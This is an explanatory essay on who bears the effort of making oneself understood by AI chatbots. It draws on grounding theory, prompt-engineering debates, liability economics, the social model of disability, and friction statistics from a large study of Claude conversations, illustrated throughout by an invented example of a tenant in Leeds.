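# Who bears the cost of adapting in conversations between people and AI systems

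## The work of making oneself understood by an AI system

Adaptation cost is the time, effort and money a person must spend, and the information they must disclose, to get a usable answer from an AI system, beyond what the task itself requires. Chatbots and assistants run on large language models ("models"), which learn to produce language from large amounts of text. A model works from a prompt, which is whatever the user types, says or uploads. Prompts often leave out something the model needs, so the user has to explain, correct and try again. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found friction, defined as any event that slows a user's progress towards a goal, in about half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

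An invented example shows the parts of this work. A tenant in Leeds has had no heating for nine days and wants a letter to her landlord. She types six words on her phone to a chatbot on its free plan (formulation). It writes a page and a half based on American housing law, so she tells it she lives in England (repair, because she corrects a misunderstanding). The second letter uses the right country's law but threatens to stop the rent, which she badly wants to avoid, so she rewords the whole request (reformulation). She adds that her daughter has asthma and that she is two weeks behind with the rent, which she has told nobody (disclosure). The third letter is short and civil and cites section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985. She spends ten minutes confirming that the section exists and covers boilers (checking). When she asks for one last change, she has reached the free plan's limit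 and can either pay for a subscription or wait until the evening (money, and the choice between persisting and giving up). She waits, and the next time she needs a letter, she starts with "England" and "short" (learning the system's habits).

### What belongs to the cost

It is hard to judge which effort goes "beyond what the task itself requires". The tenant would also have had to tell a helpful neighbour how long the heating had been off, so saying it once is part of getting a letter written. Finding out by trial and error that she had to mention England to the chatbot was extra work. But she may have realised that she wanted to keep the peace only when she saw a draft that didn't, in which case the redrafting helped her work out what she wanted. Saving effort can also defeat the purpose of a conversation. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) gives the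 example of a student who gets the right answer at once and so has a short conversation, but may learn nothing from it.

Putting a question into words is the part of this work people notice least, because it takes so little effort among acquaintances. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) compares asking a teacher a question with asking a model the same question. The teacher knows the student and can fill in what the question omits, while the model lacks that background and gives a generic answer.

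Checking an answer includes reading and understanding it. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examines more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, and reports more breakdowns when people wanted research, comparison or analysis of their own situation than when they wanted a simple fact. Wrong answers to those more complex requests are also the hardest for a layperson to spot.

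The clearest accounts of giving up come from students. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, along with their notes on how each one went. One student stopped a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another fell back on "simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well", having both given up on harder tasks and learned what the system handled reliably. A third got a bland answer and called it preferable, given how little the chatbot knew about them. That student accepted a worse result rather than disclose more.

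People adjust to a model's habits even in a simple word game. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play a game in which two partners each write a word, see both, and repeat until they write the same one. Games took 8.4 rounds on average with a model (GPT-4o, now an old one) and 6.4 with another person. With the model, players chose words less closely related to their partner's last word, and it made no difference whether they believed the partner was human. They probably noticed that the model was choosing words close to theirs, and so made less effort to match its words. Adapting to a system can therefore mean accommodating it less, though these pairs still needed more rounds.

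Chatbot companies sell higher usage limits and often better models by subscription, while firms that build on a model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. Firms that pay by the token pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Common ground and least collaborative effort

Psychologists of language had a theory of this work decades before chatbots. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, treat conversation as a joint activity, like playing a duet. Common ground is what both partners know and know they share. They add to it by grounding, in which one presents an utterance and the other gives evidence of having understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", or a next remark that fits. They move on once understanding is "sufficient for current purposes". A phone number needs closer checking than gossip, so someone taking one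 down will repeat it digit by digit.

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports an earlier experiment on how partners divide the effort. Eight pairs of students took part, with a screen between the partners and the same twelve abstract paper figures in front of each. One student, the director, had to get the other to put the figures in a given order, and they did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

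Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the transcripts with a principle of least collaborative effort: partners try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the first attempt at a phrase until both accept it. The directors often offered a rough phrase in a questioning tone and let the partner accept it, add to it or replace it. Older theories had assumed that each speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will be understood without the partner's help. When a speaker puts less effort into the first wording, the partner has to put more into repairing it. Speakers skimp on the first wording because they are short of time, because the matter is too complex to say in one go, or because they don't know what the listener will accept. The tenant was in this last position, since she had no way of knowing that the country was missing until the American letter arrived.

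All this assumes a partner who does the rest of the work of reaching an understanding, and chatbots have often failed to do it. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared logs of people using OpenAI's models with dialogues in which a human played the assistant. Users clarified three times as often as the models did, and followed up about sixteen times as often. When both parties were human, they clarified at similar rates (3% of the user's turns, 2% of the assistant's). In 45% of their turns, the models instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. The tasks in the two sets of dialogues differed, and the models are several generations old, so the exact ratios may not hold for current systems.

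Over-responding makes more work for the reader, even though it looks generous. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both bear the other seven, which include delays, faults and repairs. Long-windedness therefore tires a human speaker as well as the listener, which usually limits how long people talk. A chatbot lacks this limit, because a long answer uses a little of its operator's computing but takes its user several minutes to read.

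In conversation between people, a fitting reply is good evidence that the listener has understood. It is weaker evidence when it comes from an AI model, which produces fluent replies that seem to fit almost any prompt, including one it has misinterpreted. The user therefore has to check the reply for misunderstanding instead of relying on it as they normally would.

The directors' eight-word descriptions also depended on the history built up over five earlier rounds. A chatbot that opens every conversation afresh makes its user start again each time. Some assistants now keep a memory between conversations, but that may not be enough. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) starts from the premise that common ground needs evidence of acceptance, and examines whether common ground survives when a system compresses a conversation into stored notes. The notes could easily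 record that the tenant lives in England but omit her wish not to threaten the landlord.

In human conversation, people with less standing already do more than their share of the work of reaching an understanding. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that an army private cannot interrupt an officer who is dressing him down to ask what the officer means. They also note that in one study of job interviews, interviewers often opened side exchanges to clarify what was said, but applicants never did. Comparing a chatbot with human conversation in general flatters the chatbot in this respect, so the fair comparison is with a willing human helper.

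Some evidence suggests that the division of effort matters for results. Imai and colleagues scored sessions between people and AI systems by the quality of the product minus the effort the interaction took, then compared the best quarter with the worst. In the best sessions, the system spent 44% of its turns probing (asking questions to clarify or redirect), compared with 27% in the worst. Users made an average of 0.22 repairs per session in the best and 0.83 in the worst. The comparison is partly circular, since every repair adds words and words lower the score. The number of probes per session was the same in both groups, but the best sessions had about half as many turns.

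### How a model learns to follow instructions

Training helps to explain why a model answers when a person might have asked for clarification. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. This teaches it language and a good deal of knowledge, but it may still continue a question with more questions. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

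*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developers who wanted their model to be safe, accurate, helpful and good at following instructions. A program cannot simply verify that an answer is helpful, so they combined automatic checks, rubrics that a judge applied to each task, and reward models, which learn to predict human judgements. The aims conflicted because a more helpful answer could be less accurate, and following an instruction could be unsafe.

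Each of these aims is an alignment target, a property that developers train a model to have and test for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) frames alignment as a choice of the properties that a system must satisfy. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers trained a small model separately on 64 targets, each a set of six values, and tested how well each version kept to its set when they inserted contrary text into its responses.

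Developers cannot train a model on "helpful" directly, so they use something measurable in its place. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) separates the ideal goal, a helpful, honest and harmless model, from the formalised goal used in training, such as annotators' preferences between answers. The two can differ because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, a rater may prefer an answer that the person who sent the prompt cannot use. A rater comparing two landlord letters, for example, would not know that the tenant owed rent and would not have to write the follow-up message. Some training now takes that message into account, as in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), which subtracts a small penalty for turns and length from the model's reward.

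### Size, distribution and responsibility

People arguing about chatbots easily confuse three separate questions: how much work adapting takes, how that work is divided, and who should do it.

The amount of work can vary widely for the same result. Imai and colleagues found travel-planning sessions in the same top quality band whose interaction cost, a weighted count of the tokens that user and system wrote, ranged from 854 to 60,324. The distribution of work includes both the split between user and system and the spread across users. An average can hide that spread. If a new model halves the work for people who write long, exact prompts but changes nothing for people who type six words on a phone, the average amount of work falls and the gap between the two groups grows.

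Neither figure shows who ought to do the work of adapting. The principle of least collaborative effort describes how cooperative partners behave, and it doesn't follow that a company owes its customers the same. One could think it proper that users do most of the repairing, since only they know what they want. But even a small burden might seem unjust if it falls mainly on people with little time to spare.

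### What can be counted

Software can log much of this work. The metrics in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) include messages, keystrokes, backspaces, edits to messages already sent, separate conversation threads, session length and the time the page spent out of view.

Turns are the easiest measure of this work to count and perhaps the most misleading. Many turns can be a sign of trouble or of care. In the student conversations that Ojewale and colleagues collected, failed attempts averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. But Shao and colleagues found that conversations nearly doubled, from 6.5 turns to 12.4, between the most trivial tasks and the most serious, where the extra turns may well reflect care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) notes that few turns may indicate either an efficient user or one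 who relies on the model's analysis. Turns also differ in how much effort they take and whether they are needed. An assistant wastes a question when it asks a shopper to confirm their only order, but not when it proposes a replacement that only the shopper can approve. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) built a measure that gives extra weight to questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their view of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time, excluding ties.

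The number of words a user types is a closer measure of the work of formulating a request, though a long prompt may only show that the writer knows the subject well. Imai and colleagues concede that token counts leave out attention, frustration and the effort of judging whether an answer is correct. A token count would not include the ten minutes the tenant spent consulting the Landlord and Tenant Act.

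Measuring time in minutes would capture them, provided it included the time she spent looking elsewhere. Time can also give a different result from the turn count. Sankar and colleagues tested a system that interviews the user and then writes the prompt, and the average number of turns with the answering model fell from 6.25 to 1. Total time was similar (44.0 and 46.5 minutes). With four participants, the study proves little about the system, but it does show that a designer can shift work from one measure to another. The same participants also reported a lower workload with the interview, a difference that neither turns nor time would have captured.

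Asking users how a session went is an obvious but unreliable supplement. In one of Imai and colleagues' two datasets, among sessions of similar quality, users were less satisfied with those that took more effort. In the other, which had only 42 sessions, people were more confident in their work after sessions that took more effort. One student in the *MonitrLLM* pilot sent 16 follow-up messages and found about a tenth of the content inaccurate, but still rated the conversation four out of five.

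Abandoned attempts are the hardest to detect. Shaikh and colleagues could identify some of them because the users came back. In 10.7% of sessions in one dataset, the user restarted a request from the previous half hour. If a user never returns, the log looks the same whether she got her letter or decided to phone the landlord instead. None of the four counts measures disclosure, such as the tenant's mention of her arrears, which was one short line in a message she had to send anyway.

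## Five views on who should do the adapting

The tenant in Leeds needed three attempts to get a letter she could send, and people who write about AI systems disagree about who should have prevented the two failed ones. Some would have taught her to state the country and the tone in her first message. Others expect a better model to manage with the six words she wrote. A third group holds the company responsible for a chatbot that assumed American law, and a fourth wants chatbots and their users to adapt to each other. A fifth would have kept part of her effort, because a bad draft may have shown her that she didn't want a quarrel with the landlord.

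### Users should learn to prompt

People who regret the need for prompting skill, or "prompt engineering", like to call it "a bug, not a feature". Simon Willison, a software developer, rejects that description in *In defense of prompt engineering* (2023). He describes a field whose rules keep shifting and where mistakes can have serious consequences. He expects the skill to grow deeper for many years instead of becoming obsolete.

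Nobody expects a librarian to fetch the right book before the reader has said anything, and people who learned to choose good search terms got more out of the web than people who didn't. On this view, wording a request to an AI system is a similar skill. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on people who make software by describing it to an AI system, summarises earlier research as showing that the quality of the output depends on how well the request is worded, not on how hard the task is. If that is right, a person who words requests well can get good results even on hard tasks. Some programming teams already treat prompts like code, keeping them in shared files with a version history and retesting old conversations after a change.

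Skill also gives people control. A tenant who knows to write "England, short, civil, no threats" can use that knowledge with any company's chatbot. She doesn't have to wait for the chatbot to be redesigned, and she depends less on a developer's guess about what the average customer wants.

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) respond to this position in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*. They describe its defenders as believing that models already behave well when the instructions are good enough, so the remedy is to educate users. Jo and colleagues accept that prompting techniques often work, but point out that people doing exploratory tasks don't yet know what help they need, and that training may not reach everyone who would need it.

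Another difficulty with teaching people to prompt is that some of what they must learn is arbitrary. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, even sophisticated users find prompting fragile, and a stray "TODO" comment in a programmer's file can change what the model produces. Learning to state one's purpose makes a person a better writer, but knowing which stray comments affect a particular model is probably of little use elsewhere. The case for teaching therefore depends on how much of the skill is of lasting use and whether the people who struggle most can learn it.

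A post on the education scholar Punya Mishra's website, *ChatGPT does not have a user manual. Let's not create one* (2024), takes a middle position. It argues that a fixed set of techniques is unlikely to help for long, and that flexible habits of thought will serve people better. It also cautions that people taught that every prompt needs careful construction may stop playing with the system, which is how people find uses that no course would have listed.

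### Better models will do away with most of the cost

Logan Kilpatrick is among those who call prompting a bug. The Decoder's *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"* reports the view he gave while he was OpenAI's developer relations manager. He said special wording sometimes improves performance by about five percent. He expected the effort needed for good results to fall to a tenth of what it was, and thought nobody would then bother with special wording. He also expected AI systems to turn rough requests into detailed prompts.

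The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay's undated blog post *Prompt Engineering* gives a reason to expect this. In statistics, a combination of many mediocre predictive models usually beats one model carefully built by an expert. The post argues that, similarly, a system that can easily produce many weaker attempts, compare them and combine the best parts will overtake a single perfect prompt. Such a system might draft the tenant's letter under English, Scottish and American law, detect conflicts between the drafts, and look for a clue about which law applies, instead of relying on the tenant's wording.

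Old prompting techniques may even do harm. Khan (2025) tested prompts on successive OpenAI models and argues in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* that strict rules that prevented mistakes in a weaker model made a stronger one too literal. He thinks more capable models need simpler prompts. If he is right, a school that spent a year teaching pupils the strict rules would have taught them habits that worsen their results with newer models.

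Some of the work of adapting comes from what models haven't been told, but this forecast assumes it all comes from what they can't do. A more capable model might infer from the tenant's spelling, or from the word "flat", that she lives in England. It cannot infer that she is two weeks behind with the rent, because she has told nobody. The forecast also doesn't help people who need a letter this week, or who use a free plan that gets the better models late.

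Kilpatrick's view is also less hostile to teaching than the slogan suggests. He expects prompting tricks to disappear, but he compares prompting itself to communicating efficiently with people, and thinks reading, writing and speaking will matter more as special prompts matter less.

### Makers owe the adaptation

The claim that the system's makers should do the adapting draws on ideas from disability politics and the economics of accidents.

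In November 1975 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British organisation of disabled people, met the Disability Alliance, a federation campaigning over disabled people's incomes. Their record of the meeting, *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), became a founding text of what people now call the social model of disability. Paul Hunt read out the Union's position that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". On this view, an impairment is a condition of the body, and disability is the exclusion that society adds to it. A wheelchair user has an impairment, but steps at the entrance are what keep her out of a building. The opposing medical model, as *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) describes it, treats disability as a personal deficit to correct.

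The Union cared about the cause because it determines where to direct effort. It saw poverty as one symptom of exclusion, so a campaign confined to benefits would not address the cause. Someone who reasons this way about chatbots will be suspicious of prompt training, because if a system serves only people who write in a certain way, teaching people to write that way treats the symptom.

In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI research. They reject the idea that there is one normal way for people to function, and ask researchers to examine how AI systems shift work onto disabled people. For instance, disabled users of personalised systems often have to collect extra data and help tune the model before it works for them. They also think accessible AI, which web standards and accessibility laws already support, is too modest a goal, because accessibility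 projects often treat the able-bodied user as the ideal and fit everyone else to it.

Applying the social model to users in general stretches it. The Union was describing an oppressed group that society excluded from education, work, transport and housing, and a fluent writer who has to rephrase a request is not in that position. But the model still provides a useful test, which is whether the difficulty would exist if someone had built the system differently. A chatbot could have avoided giving the tenant an American letter by asking where she lived, but she would still have been unsure how hard to press her landlord, however it was designed.

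The 1975 meeting was also about control. Both organisations had agreed that disabled people should, with advice and help, take control of their own lives, and that experts should promote this. Union speakers then objected that some thirty experts had worked out the Alliance's detailed proposals before its constitution guaranteed disabled people a part in the work. By that standard, a company that quietly guesses what its disabled customers need may treat them wrongly even if it saves them effort.

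The economic argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman calls Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* the most important book on tort theory (the theory of liability for harm) in fifty years. Lawyers had mostly asked who was at fault. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to prevent the accident at low cost, without having to prove fault. The main aim is to minimise the combined cost of injuries and of avoiding them. He also counted the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system.

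In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, John Wentworth (2023) explains why it matters who the law holds liable. In his example, sparks from a steam train set fire to a farmer's crops, and the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to grow clover, which burns less easily. According to the economist Ronald Coase's theorem, if bargaining is free, the farmer will plant clover no matter who is liable, because a liable railway would pay the farmer to do it. Bargaining is seldom free, so as a rule of thumb the law should start by holding liable whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

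For mass products, Wentworth thinks the maker is usually that party. He describes an aircraft, possibly the B-52 bomber, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear side by side. Pilots kept pulling up the wheels as they landed, and were blamed for it, until someone fitted a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. Even if taking care is easy each time, somebody will always be tired or distracted across millions of uses. A commenter on the post adds that the maker only has to change the design once, while without the change every user has to keep taking care.

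Some invented figures show how strong this can be. Suppose each of ten million users loses a minute a week because the country is left out. If an hour of their time is worth £12, they lose £2 million a week in total, so a fix that costs the developer £2 million would save users that much in seven days. But each user loses only 20p a week, which is too little for anyone to bargain over with the company, so Coase's costless bargain never happens.

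Wentworth writes about harm that a court could value in money, but nobody can sue over a wasted minute. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that lawsuits serve people badly when each loss is too small to justify one, however large the total. Adaptation cost is an extreme case. The principle can still guide who ought to do the work, even where no one could enforce it as a liability rule. Under it, Wentworth expects companies to pass some of their costs on in prices, which would spread the burden as money over all customers instead of leaving it as lost time with those who get stuck.

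Comparing one fix with millions of workarounds is not always enough to identify the cheapest avoider. *Mapping AI Policy* considers a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added warnings, the platform carrying the text could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. The paper suggests that developers and deployers are probably best placed to prevent hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Jack Solowey applies the same test in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and concludes that a securities firm using a general model is better placed than the model's developer to avoid breaking securities law. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh,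 2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that whether the developer or the operator should be liable can change as the technology develops, and that making the operator liable helps only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

Another of Wentworth's commenters thinks the cheapest avoider is often the victim, since it costs less to lock an heirloom in a vault than to make a backpack that can't carry stolen heirlooms. In the tenant's case, the developer can most easily find out her country, and can link section 11 to the text of the Act so that she can check it in seconds. Only she can tell the system about her arrears and her wish to keep the peace. Under the economic argument, makers should do a large share of the adapting when many users have the same problem, and a small share when the problem differs from user to user.

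People who hold makers responsible can also object to conversation itself as the interface. Menus and buttons show users what a program can do, and users gradually learn its rules by looking. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a chatbot removes "the visible scaffolding" and leaves people with no limit on what they might type. They then form false ideas of what the system can do, and these ideas may last.

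Researchers call one result the gulf of envisioning. *DimSteer* (2026) describes it as a problem with two parts: users can't foresee what a model might produce, and they struggle to turn a vague goal into instructions. They may be unable to start writing a prompt. Or, according to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, they may revise repeatedly with nothing to compare the results against, and lose track of which version worked.

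Critics of chat would let people choose from visible options. Recognising the right tone among several is easier than describing it from scratch, so *DimSteer* presents a writing tool that finds ways a text's style could vary and turns them into controls. Ben Shneiderman had already argued in 1983 for "direct manipulation", in which people act on visible objects and see the effect at once instead of typing commands. *Conversations in Space* (2026), on alternatives to the single running thread of a chat, cites his paper. With such a tool, the tenant would have had a menu set to "United States", which she would have corrected before the first draft, and a slider from friendly to stern.

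Jo and colleagues add that the prompt box shapes how people think. Its single empty field encourages people to make a single request, and a subscription makes each further prompt feel free, so they type quickly instead of working out what they need.

The best argument for chat is that a form contains only what its designer foresaw. The tenant's daughter has asthma, and few designers of a letter-writing page would have included a field for that. Jo and colleagues concede that interface research tends to produce tools for one kind of task, such as coding or brainstorming, while people use a general chatbot for many kinds. They hope for interfaces that adapt to the task, and call this an open problem. The argument is therefore more persuasive against making chat the default for common, predictable tasks than against having a text box at all.

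### People and systems should adapt to each other

In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) argue that it is inadequate to treat alignment as a process in which only the AI system changes. The group, from universities, Google and OpenAI, wants people and AI systems to adapt to each other continuously, because people change their behavior in response to AI systems, and those changes in turn affect the systems. They also want people to have the means to question a system and to reconsider how they use it.

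*OptAgent* (2026) reaches a similar position from practical work on AI agents for running buildings. These systems use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. When a request is vague, the agent plans badly and the error spreads through every later step. Users gradually learn to state their goals, their limits and the output they expect, and agents have to learn to ask for what is missing. The paper recommends request templates and rounds of clarification, which take some work from both users and agents.

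People already share the work of adapting when they talk to each other. The pairs in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment sharply reduced their work over six rounds, and neither partner could have done that alone. Someone who wants the same from chatbots can reasonably object that the other views assign the work before anyone knows which side can do each part more easily.

A stronger version would make the user's share of the work an alignment target. Jo and colleagues argue that alignment research should optimise how a conversation divides mental work between user and system. They express part of the problem as a quantity for the developer to minimise:

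expected cost of a wrong answer + λ × cost of gathering more context

The second cost includes the user's impatience at being questioned, and λ (lambda) sets how much that counts. If λ is very high, the chatbot guesses without asking anything, and if it is very low, the chatbot asks the tenant a long list of questions before writing her letter. Jo and colleagues allow that the right value may vary between users, and leave the choice to the developer as a matter of policy. Technical proposals for training models to strike this balance already exist, but they don't settle whose impatience should determine λ.

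Some of the sharpest warnings come from writers who favour mutual adaptation. *SPEAR* (2026) argues that a person's adaptation to a system counts as alignment only if their expectations and reliance come to match what the system can do. The student in the *MonitrLLM* project who settled for a bland answer had adapted, but by that standard adapting was not enough. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) warns of "shifting alignment labour onto users" who lack the time, ability or wish to do it. It proposes making users' participation optional and still holding developers responsible for defaults and biases.

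These warnings concern the most important premise of mutual adaptation, that both sides can adapt. A company can change its chatbot for everyone overnight, while the tenant can change only her own habits, which a new version of the model may make useless. When the parties are this unequal, "both should adapt" can easily come to mean that users adapt and the company does so when it chooses.

### Some effort is worth keeping

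Supporters of the other views treat effort as something to reduce or share out. Jo and colleagues argue that AI systems often do too much of a person's thinking. They say that people often approach a chatbot before they know what they want, which they would normally work out by sketching, trying ideas and rejecting some. A system that treats a half-formed request as a finished instruction makes those decisions for them.

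In their plainest example, a student who asks for a draft essay gets a polished text with a structure, tone and content she never considered. Another user, whose real problem is exhaustion, asks how to be more productive and gets a list of tips. Jo and colleagues name three kinds of harm: the system may act before the user has formed an intention, the user may feel satisfied now but be worse off later, or the first answer may anchor the user's later thinking. They say writing a good prompt is hard largely because it makes people examine their own goals and doubts, and a system that removes the need for the prompt may also remove that examination.

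Checking is the other effort that people want to protect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the objection that users will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. To authorise them well, the user has to follow a plan of many steps while it is running, which is much more demanding. *SPEAR* similarly does not assume that more trust, less checking or wider delegation is an improvement. If the tenant had been authorising a payment instead of a letter, few people would call her ten minutes of checking a waste.

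The obvious problem with giving users extra work is that they don't like it. Jo and colleagues report that users prefer short prompts and quick responses, and acknowledge "a genuine tension between usability and paternalism". Users can also avoid obstacles meant to help them. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants changed how they worked to accommodate friction that researchers had deliberately added to chatbots. Some of what participants added made their prompts longer without necessarily containing any new reasoning.

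Protecting effort makes sense only if a system can distinguish effort that makes people think from effort that merely tires them. This is hard. In Jo and colleagues' own example, the same mathematical problem might come from a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer who wants the answer, and the system can't tell which from the message alone. The effort also varies with the person. A question meant to prompt reflection takes a fast typist five seconds to answer, but may take someone who types with a switch several minutes.

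### Which views fit together

Willison and Kilpatrick disagree about whether prompting has a future, but both could support a course that taught people to state their purpose, supply the facts that only they know and question the reply. Such a course would still be useful after a new model came out. Mishra's website comes close to this compromise. The two would disagree about a course in special phrases, which might be out of date before the term ended.

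People who expect better models to solve the problem and people who think makers owe the adaptation want the same chatbot, but they disagree about whether companies will build it on their own. Commercial pressure will probably remove problems that annoy paying customers. It is weaker for someone who types six words on a free plan, and weaker still for a small group whose needs are expensive to meet. A duty on makers matters most where that pressure is weak.

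That duty can coexist with users keeping some effort, because the cheapest-avoider test already leaves them the work only they can do, most clearly deciding what they want. The two conflict over control, because a developer who decides that struggle is good for people is making the kind of decision that the Union wanted disabled people to make for themselves. Letting users turn off the extra questions would ease the conflict, though the people most inclined to skip the thinking might be the first to do so.

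Prompt training and the social model conflict in principle, but people can pursue both for a time. Someone can show a wheelchair user the level entrance at the back today and still demand a ramp at the front. The risk is that the back entrance works well enough for everyone to forget the ramp. By contrast, a system can't both minimise a user's effort and make her stop to think, so anyone who holds that alignment should simply reduce effort has to reject the case for keeping some effort.

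The view that people and AI systems should both adapt is compatible with almost any position, which is both a strength and a weakness. Until its supporters say how much each side should adapt, a company that wants to change nothing can agree with them.

### Where they part

Much of the disagreement is about where breakdowns start. Teaching users seems sensible if the usual cause is that they leave out what only they could know, but the makers bear more responsibility if models ignore what users did say or answer when they should have asked. The facts may not settle every case, because the tenant left out her country and the chatbot didn't ask for it, and either omission can count as the start.

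It also matters whether the cost is uneven. A small burden that falls equally on everyone gives little reason for a duty on makers. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) contains a mathematical model in which inequality arises without anyone intending it. Each user sends the system a signal of what she wants, and a clearer signal takes more effort. The system fills in the vague parts from its own idea of the average user, so that

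output = (1 − w) × signal + w × average

where w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the signal gets vaguer. Someone whose wishes are close to the average can be vague and still get roughly what she wants. Someone far from it has to explain more or accept an answer meant for other people, and beyond a certain distance she does better without the system. The model doesn't establish who those people are in practice.

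How long any remedy is needed depends on whether the burden of adapting shrinks as AI systems become more capable. Systems that are better at inferring what users mean would reduce the work of wording and rewording requests, but could leave users with about as much disclosure and checking as before. A lower average burden would satisfy Kilpatrick, but not those who object that some users bear more of it than others.

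Teaching has to remain useful after the next model arrives and help the people who began furthest behind, not just improve the prompts of those who attend a course. Otherwise, AI literacy policy will mostly benefit people who were already managing.

Moving the work of adapting to the system raises safety concerns. If a chatbot assumes, without saying so, that a tenant in Leeds is asking about England, it will usually be right, but she will have no warning when it is wrong. To guess well, it may also need to store facts about her that she would rather it didn't keep. Those who think makers have a duty to do the adapting and those who put their faith in better models both need systems that can take over this work without hiding mistakes or intruding on users' privacy.

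To make effort an alignment target, developers also need a measure that separates wasted effort from useful effort. A developer who trained a model only to shorten conversations might get one that asked the tenant nothing, assumed which country she was in, and wrote the wrong letter more persuasively.

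## Whether breakdowns start with the user or the model

The largest count of where breakdowns start, by Shao and colleagues, covers 249,834 conversations held on the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Friction occurred in 49.7% of them. It came from the user alone in 19.4% of those cases, from the model alone in 38.6%, and from both in 42.0%.

When users alone caused the breakdown, they had nearly always left something out of the request. Hostile intent accounted for 0.6%. The most common cause on the model's side was a limit on what it could do (28.5%), followed by hallucination (8.3%). In the mixed cases, the user wrote something vague and the model misread it.

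An incomplete request played some part in about 61% of the friction, and a failing of the model played some part in about 81%. People could accurately cite the first figure to argue for training users to write prompts, or the second to argue for placing a duty on makers.

Both figures depend on how a model sorted the conversations. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read any of them. Anthropic ran them through Clio, a tool in which a model answers set questions about each conversation, and gave the researchers only grouped results. The question about causes included an underspecified prompt among its examples for the user's side and a lack of context among those for the AI's side. Both fit the case of the tenant in Leeds who didn't mention England. Neither side's examples included failing to ask for missing details, so the labelling model was unlikely to count that as a cause.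 A chatbot that did ask could even add to the total, because the definition of friction includes clarification loops.

The researchers checked the model's labels on only ten conversations per question, taken from WildChat, a public collection. Their own labels matched the model's 56% of the time at first. They then reworded the questions until the model agreed with them on all ten, so the final agreement shows little about how well the wording works on other conversations. A later run on 10,000 conversations tested whether the answers varied enough to be informative, but not whether they were right.

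Vague requests were common in the same data, which is a reason not to treat vagueness as a personal failing. On a six-point scale of how precisely people worded their requests, the most common score was 2. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole job at once. Requests for the most serious tasks were only about a fifth more precise than requests for the most trivial ones. Developers can therefore expect vague requests to be the norm.

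### Getting a conversation back on course

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, people took an active step to fix the problem. The rest mostly left it to the model or changed the subject. The most common response was direct repair (49.7%), which often meant pasting in text from a page or file that Claude couldn't open. Another 22.3% reworded the request.

Repairs were productive in 61.8% of cases, and attempts to check for a misunderstanding, such as clarifying questions, in 67.1%. Results were best when users challenged the model's reasoning (81.5%), asked for something simpler (80.3%) or corrected a factual error (76.8%). Rewording did worse. It was unproductive in 19.8% of cases when users changed only the language, and in 40.4% when it followed the removal of an image, probably because rewording, unlike a correction, often gives the model no new information.

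People who correct a factual error already know the fact, and someone who doesn't know it may only be able to reword, so it would be rash to conclude that users should argue more and reword less. The same tool also assigned the outcome labels, and it counted friction as productive if the user and Claude worked through the difficulty and made progress. A correction that Claude accepted would meet that description almost automatically, whether or not the user could use the result.

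Some friction was productive rather than a sign of failure. In about a third of topics (33.0%), friction was common and a high share of it was productive. These topics contained 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. They included software debugging, embedded hardware, brand design and music, where people often find out what they want by seeing what is wrong with a draft. Some people would want a chatbot to keep this kind of friction.

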